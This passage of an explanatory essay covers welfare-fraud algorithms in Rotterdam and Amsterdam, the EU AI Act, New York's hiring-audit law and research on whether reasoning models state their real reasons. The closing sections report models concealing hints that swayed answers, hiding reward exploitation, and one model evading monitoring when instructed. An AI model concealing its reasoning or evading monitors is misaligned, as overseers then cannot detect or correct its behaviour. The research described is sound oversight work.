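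Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged particular groups too often, but the city told the reporters that nobody had used it. According to a WIRED article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund carries, the city had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. So the auditors' less detailed check did more to protect welfare recipients than the analysis published two years later.

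### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications for ones worth investigating. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. It chose a type of model that people can inspect, with only 15 inputs, none of which named a protected characteristic such as gender or race.

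The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse obtained the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 18% | 14% |
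| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 44% | 26% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33% | 40% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. Chouldechova had proved the same conflict unavoidable for COMPAS. It arises here because investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, compared with about 47% of the Dutch ones. Those judgements may have been biased.

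Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that no group would face more than its share of needless investigations. It reweighted the training examples and retrained the model. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the rest, it did the opposite. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

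From June to August 2023 the city tried the new model on all incoming applications, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but their chance of finding something barely changed. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed the excess investigations by raising the threshold for flagging, but could not easily explain the reversal in bias. The city shelved the project that November.

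*Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, records three impact assessments, including one on privacy. The reversal showed up only in a trial on live applications. An assessor relying on earlier data would have approved a model that behaved differently in use.

European data protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse individual records, so the reporters designed the tests and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but a dishonest city could have made up the numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, and the totals largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, which was a more practical problem. Lighthouse, which published its analysis in 2025, still considers this arrangement a possible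 model for auditing public systems.

People who knew Smart Check well drew opposite lessons from it. In an MIT Technology Review article, de Koning, who worked on the project for the city, saw progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. The digital rights advocate de Zwart thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to recipients' rights. Outside checks can't settle that disagreement, because it is partly about whether a city should score welfare applicants at all.

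### Reasons the public can assess

The Hague judges applied human rights law, but some philosophers defend a similar demand on more general grounds. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns draws on an idea best known from John Rawls. Because citizens of a free society disagree deeply about religion and morality, those who hold power over them should be able to justify its use on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. Binns applies this to automated decisions. A model contains assumptions about what counts as evidence and choices about what matters, and whoever uses it should be able to defend both on those grounds, which takes more than telling someone that the software gave them a high score.

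Rotterdam's model, for example, treated a caseworker's remark about someone's appearance as evidence of fraud. Amsterdam decided that needless investigations should be spread evenly across groups. Residents could dispute either choice only if they knew about it.

If Lazar is right that the state owes explanations to the public as a whole, a Rotterdam taxpayer who has never claimed welfare may ask how the city chooses whom to investigate.

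One objection is that reasonable people will still disagree. Each of the four measures in the Amsterdam table has sensible defenders, and public reason does not settle which is right. It does rule out some defences and require officials to choose openly, which seems about as much as one can expect of it.

The more serious difficulty is that officials can easily give acceptable reasons. Rotterdam could have said that its model learned from past investigations which cases deserved a closer look, and few people would have objected. That would have been true, but nobody could have inferred from it that the model barely beat chance or that its training data included almost no young people. The public can assess an official's reasons only if someone it trusts can test the claims behind them.

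### Would disclosure help cheats?

The Dutch state justified its secrecy to the court by arguing that citizens who knew the indicators could adjust their behaviour. This concern is sensible, since someone who hides income could stop registering vehicles in his own name or keep his score just below the threshold. Tax offices commonly keep their selection rules secret for the same reason.

The strength of the objection depends on the indicator. People cannot change their age to lower a risk score, and those who improve their Dutch to lower theirs are doing what Dutch welfare law already requires. The inputs that mattered most in Rotterdam were largely of these two kinds. The objection is stronger for SyRI's garages and bank balances, though the government had revealed those examples itself. A city can also investigate some people at random, as Rotterdam did alongside its model. Cheats cannot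 avoid a random check by changing their behaviour, and the results show whether the model does better than chance.

Article 8 requires a law that interferes with private life to be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. The secrecy of SyRI's indicators was in tension with this requirement, because the state hid them to keep people from adjusting their conduct in response. The state could fairly reply that citizens need to know what the rules forbid, not how officials look for violations. The judges did not decide this point because the law failed on other grounds.

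A confidential review would avoid the risks of gaming and of exposing trade secrets. Fear of gaming does not explain why the state did not give verifiable information even to the court.

### What the AI Act asks developers to prove

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. It treats some uses as high-risk, including hiring, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits. Developers of such systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Before release, they must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system satisfies those requirements.

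For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, Article 43 lets the developer carry out this assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the developer needs a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a national authority) unless it has fully applied official technical standards. When AI is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, the developer follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on official standards instead if the product's own rules allow it.

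A welfare model like Rotterdam's would therefore probably count as high-risk, yet its developer could approve it without outside review. A city that built its own, as Amsterdam did, would be developer, operator and assessor at once. The judges in The Hague had objected to a similar arrangement, in which the bodies that wanted to use the data also decided whether they needed it. The Act does let national authorities demand documents and investigate later, and it requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but they carry out that assessment themselves. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree that officials had written by hand, the Act might not cover it at all, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, though Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply to both SyRI and the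 welfare models.

The 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessment were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
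| High-risk systems for public authorities that predate these rules | 2 August 2030 |

A city that introduces a welfare model in mid-2027 could thus run it for three years before the requirements apply, unless it significantly changes the design. Assessors are also in short supply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), some notified bodies that already assess other products may temporarily assess high-risk AI before they have approval under the Act.

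Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses the output of a listed high-risk system in a decision that significantly harms them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for operators from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the operator, not the developer, has to answer, and the right applies even if a human made the final decision. AI that controls critical infrastructure is exempt.

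It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the amendments postponed, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and neither does the developer's duty to give operators the information they need for an explanation, or the operator's duty to tell people when it uses such a system on them. Until then, even if welfare recipients have this right, they might have no way of learning that there is a model to ask about.

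### Outside evaluators for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the Act itself does not require outsiders to do the testing.

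The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can try to show this by other means. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own testing. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. These exceptions are reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply. After release, signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought where there is one.

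The Commission can also check AI systems itself, through its AI Office. The 2026 amendments gave the office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and appoint independent auditors to help, but the amendments do not make these outside checks routine.

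In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, for renewable two-year terms, to help spot problems. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI and technical auditing among their fields. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a developer of these models or have a contract with one, and that their declarations of interest will be public.

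The scientific panel can issue a formal alert, by simple majority, that a model poses a concrete risk at European level (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes, and panel members may carry out the evaluation. But the panel cannot demand anything from a developer directly. A third of its members can ask the Commission to request a company's documents, but the AI Office can refuse.

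## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, before any other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the European AI Act, by contrast, most developers of hiring software will be able to assess it themselves.

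### What the law requires

The law applies to software that learns at least partly from data and produces a score, category, ranking or recommendation for job applicants or employees up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's opinion.

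The main number in an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. Then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Small samples can also fall below 0.8 by chance. If the software selected three of ten applicants in one group and five of ten in the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but a gap of two people could easily be luck.

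Auditors must report ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. For software that only scores people, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The data normally come from real applicants, and employers may pool their data. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

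Employers must publish the audit results on the jobs section of their website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. At least ten business days before using such a tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which characteristics it assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to offer one.

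The employer or the vendor hires the auditor, but the auditor must not otherwise work for either, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. Anyone else capable of impartial judgement qualifies. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors do not need the city's approval. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

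### 391 employers, 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices a few months after enforcement began. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates and gave the students up to 30 minutes per employer, about as long as a determined applicant might spend. They then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

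| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way that the rules do not cover. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have hidden an unfavourable result, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Some of these are violations and some are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may well be true. The count of notices is also probably too low, because employers can send notices by post or email and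 the students did not apply for jobs.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every public audit they could find up to November 2024. They found only 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city has no public collection of audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so only people who had saved the earlier audit could compare the two.

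The published results look good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The auditors were relying on memory rather than measurements, but their accounts suggest that the public audits overrepresent favorable results.

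### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, reports that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

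The department received only two complaints in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Applicants who haven't been told about the software have no reason to complain, so the small number doesn't necessarily mean that violations are rare.

The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Because all 32 companies came from lists of employers with public audits, published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the review could not have caught an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

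The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Its point about evidence is weak, because null compliance would leave the department without evidence whether or not employers were obeying the law.

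Enforcement may be getting stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff, a new research division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. None of this changes which software needs an audit or what the audit must measure.

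### Who decides what the law covers

An employer that gives the software's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weighs the score equally with an interview does not. Each employer decides for itself how much weight it gives the score, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

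### What the impact ratio misses

Software that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every group. A good ratio therefore does not show that a tool picks suitable people, or that it makes equally few mistakes about each group, which was the issue in the COMPAS dispute. An auditor can calculate the ratio from a spreadsheet of past applicants without running the software. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

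The required audit also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it would not have helped Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the required categories should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 30 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women is 45 out of 130, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could have impact ratios below 0.8 once such missing data was taken into account.

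Pooling different jobs is probably a more serious problem. Suppose that for a warehouse job a tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and that for a finance job these numbers are reversed. Overall, the tool selects half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. Yet in each job, one group has a ratio of 0.67. The city lets employers pool data even if they hire for different kinds of positions.

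*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tool can look fair in a pooled audit and still fail the four-fifths rule for many of the jobs it screens for. The researchers obtained records of about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022, using applicants' performance in online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that disadvantaged them. The data predate enforcement of New York's law, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the study does not show how common such bias is in the city.

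### No result requires any action

The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. The city's sample audit describes a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, unless a separate discrimination law prohibited its use.

The law's designers expected that a bad ratio would draw the attention of federal officials or private plaintiffs, so employers would choose fairer tools. But the threat of legal action also gives an employer with a bad result a reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a federal or private discrimination case could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

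The threat of federal enforcement has since weakened. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without good reason. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforces that protection. Private lawsuits continue, including one against the software company Workday by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who was rejected more than 100 times.

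### Can an audit do harm?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals. They often check whether an organisation has the right procedures and paperwork, and people find them reassuring without learning much about the work itself. Critics of AI audits similarly say that an audit can make a harmful system look legitimate, which they call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues also mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best-looking result.

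Power's description of auditing as ritual fits the city's enforcement better than it fits the audits. An impact ratio is a limited but real measurement of outcomes, and an honest auditor can find an unfavorable one. The process becomes a ritual afterwards if an employer posts a table that nobody has to act on and an official checks little more than whether it was posted.

The audits probably gave few applicants false reassurance, because even trained students struggled to find them. Employers seem more likely to be misled. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, says most companies that screen applicants with AI ask the vendor for an audit report, learn that the tool "passed" and move on. The law has no pass mark. An employer that would otherwise have tested the tool on its own vacancies might not do so, in which case the audit would have done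 harm. How often this happens is unknown.

All this is a good argument against New York's law, but a much weaker one against audits in general. Legislators could require a ratio for each job, a central collection of reports and an explanation of any result below 0.8. They could also reduce the incentive to hide bad results. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 partly does this by letting courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law borrows from New York's, but it requires employers only to give notices, not to commission audits.

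The best evidence against pooled audits also came from outside checking. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their research. Similarly, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations partly because the law had made employers publish information they could examine.

A critic could reply that audit laws will usually be weak because the companies they regulate help shape them. New York's experience offers some support for this, since industry lobbying influenced the definition of the tools that need an audit. One city's experience cannot show whether a stronger law could be passed or whether it would work.

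It also cannot show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need results over time from every employer that scores applicants, including those that now publish nothing, and evidence of how people fare without the software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs because of the law. Its applicants may be better or worse off, depending on how fair its human recruiters are, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

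## Experiments on whether reasoning models state their real reasons

An auditor in New York can calculate an impact ratio without learning why the software rejected anyone. If the employer used a reasoning model, the auditor could also read a chain of thought for each rejection. That would let the auditor check the decision only if the text included whatever determined the score. Researchers call this property faithfulness and have tested it mostly by planting hints in exam questions.

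### The hint experiment

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again with hints added, and 40 of its answers switch to the hinted option. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 cases don't count, because a model can truthfully explain its answer without mentioning a hint that made no difference.

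Models answer with some randomness, so a few answers would have matched the hinted option even without the hint. If that happens on 4 of the 100 questions, the excess of unmentioned switches is 30% − 4% = 26% of all questions.

The paired job applications work the same way. If the scores differ, researchers can check whether someone reading only the chain of thought would know that the name mattered.

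### What recent models do

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of data attached to the question. All eleven models followed it more often than chance would explain, and much of the time they did not mention it. Unmentioned switches to the hinted answer, beyond those expected by chance, ranged from 3% of questions for two models to 38% for GPT-5.5.

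A second kind of hint required a calculation. For example, the model might have to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. That gives 23 + 3 = 26, with a remainder of 2, which is option C. With these hints, unmentioned switches fell to roughly the level of chance for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed the hints often but almost always wrote out the calculation. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with an excess of 17%, though its puzzle was slightly different.

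The likely explanation is that a model can copy an answer without writing anything about it, but has to write out a calculation that it cannot do without written steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed this in 2025 after testing only Gemini models. The experiment cannot rule out that some models ignored the harder hints because they were less inclined to use them.

Models also differ in what they can do without writing out their steps. Most of the eleven models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 did almost as well without them. Evidence that one model has to write out its steps for a task therefore doesn't show that another does, and more capable models may need to write out less. More encouragingly, models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. However, nobody had told them to hide anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that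 models could stop writing out such steps if developers trained them against a monitor.

They also tested OLMo-3, a model whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. After the first stage, in which it learned from example answers, it often reached the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. In one chain of thought it wrote, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it towards preferred answers, it followed hints less often but left them unmentioned in a larger share of cases. It tended to rework its argument until it arrived at the hinted option. An auditor would have found the earlier version's text much more useful, even though that version was easier to mislead.

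### Earlier results and how far to trust the percentages

The experiment goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as an answer attributed to an expert swayed language models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic researchers adapted it to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint:

- a person suggests an answer
- the model appears to have given that answer earlier
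- a visual pattern marks the answer
- data attached to the question contains the answer
- code for grading the test reveals it
- the prompt offers the answer as improperly obtained information

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor reasons to trust a chain of thought. Further training that rewarded correct answers made models modestly more likely to disclose hints, but the improvement then levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

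Young repeated the experiment with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did. Models disclosed hints least often when the hint matched their own earlier answer (35.5%) or a person's suggestion (53.9%).

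These figures depend partly on what counts as mentioning a hint. For example, a chain of thought might repeat the hinted answer without saying that the hint was the reason for choosing it. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same method produced both figures. The difference between 25% and 90% is too large for a difference in classification method to explain.

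### Catching behaviour without a faithful account

An auditor may not need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. If the model is cheating on a task, it may be enough that its chain of thought reveals the cheating. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that monitorability is what matters for most practical purposes, and that it depends on the reader as well as the text. Their example is a faithful chain of thought in French, which is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French.

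Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found cases with evidence for either faithfulness or monitorability but not both. In one study, models looked for security flaws in code. Changing the internal activity linked to a written reasoning step sometimes changed the verdict, which is some evidence that the step played a part in reaching it. But a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, could not reliably tell good analyses from bad ones. On one model's analyses, the jury's grades matched human grades 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

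In the other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate the cause. The monitor's success provides little evidence about the chain of thought, since a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention evaluations generalise the hint experiment by changing something in the model's input and testing whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can find the necessary step. In outcome-property evaluations, the testers already know something about the result. If a model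 passes every test on an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to detect this.

The monitor is usually another language model. OpenAI scores it by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest work that it clears. They equal one minus the false negative rate and one minus the false positive rate, the two error rates discussed in the COMPAS dispute. The monitor's score is the product of the true positive and true negative rates, so a monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

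Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats on 1% of tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but it catches no cheating, so the product is 0. The product also makes it fairer to compare models that cheat at different rates.

OpenAI found most of the frontier models it tested fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked far better than watching only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, so a developer could switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer and get similar performance with better monitorability, though this takes more computation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined. In one test, however, monitors had great difficulty detecting when a model was telling users what they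 wanted to hear.

OpenAI designed and ran these tests and supplied the main monitor, and its own models tended to score higher than its competitors' models. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it gave outsiders good reason to want to repeat the tests. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave them most of what they needed in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) then used these evaluations on a new model, Beam. It compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought. OpenAI's own comparison had included only three outside models, all of which exposed their full chains of thought.

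### Models gain control over what they write

A monitor is less useful if a model can choose what to leave out of its chain of thought. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), OpenAI tested this ability by telling models, for example, to write their reasoning only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The 13 models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and further training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but noted that obeying a style rule is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention.

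By September that reassurance was out of date. According to Forkast, the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which also does some of its reasoning outside text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to write down incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. The system card also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is good news, but developers must now rely more on the model's good behaviour because they are less able to catch bad behaviour.

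Other developers report smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length, though it called the model harder to monitor than its predecessors.

Controllability is an imperfect warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared it with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and evaluation used. But evidence of a wider decline no longer comes only from that measure, or only from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release. On 2 December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*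 that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### A warning from 2025

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The 41 authors came from rival developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities, nonprofits and the UK institute.

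They gave two reasons to expect useful text. The first is that some tasks require it. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each using the results of the one below. Results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text the model writes, which it then reads as new input. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the stack must therefore go through the text at some point. The second reason is that models may write out their reasoning from habit on easier tasks, though this is a weaker basis for relying on it.

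Both reasons could fail. More reinforcement learning might make the written reasoning less readable, and new designs might let models reason at length without writing. Developers might also reward chains of thought for looking good, which could teach a model to leave out bad reasoning without changing its behaviour.

OpenAI accidentally gave some models rewards that partly depended on their chains of thought, then investigated and concluded that this had probably not done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. This is a modest example of external verification working as its advocates hope, since readers did not have to take the company's word for it.

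Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well their models' chains of thought can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not recommend for or against showing the chain of thought to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but developers might respond to the risk of embarrassment by training models to write reasoning that looks safe.

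OpenAI published Astra's decline but released the model anyway. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper. In November, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

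### When written reasoning is good evidence

The case for reading chains of thought is strongest when a task needs many steps, because a model usually has to write down parts of a long plan. Past models that cheated or sabotaged a task often stated their intention. Even an incomplete explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. For Qwen 3 32B, the predictions were right 71% of the time without the explanations and 81% with them.

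A model's chain of thought may give a sensible argument for an answer that a hint had already determined, without mentioning the hint. A chain of thought that mentions cheating is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but one that mentions nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

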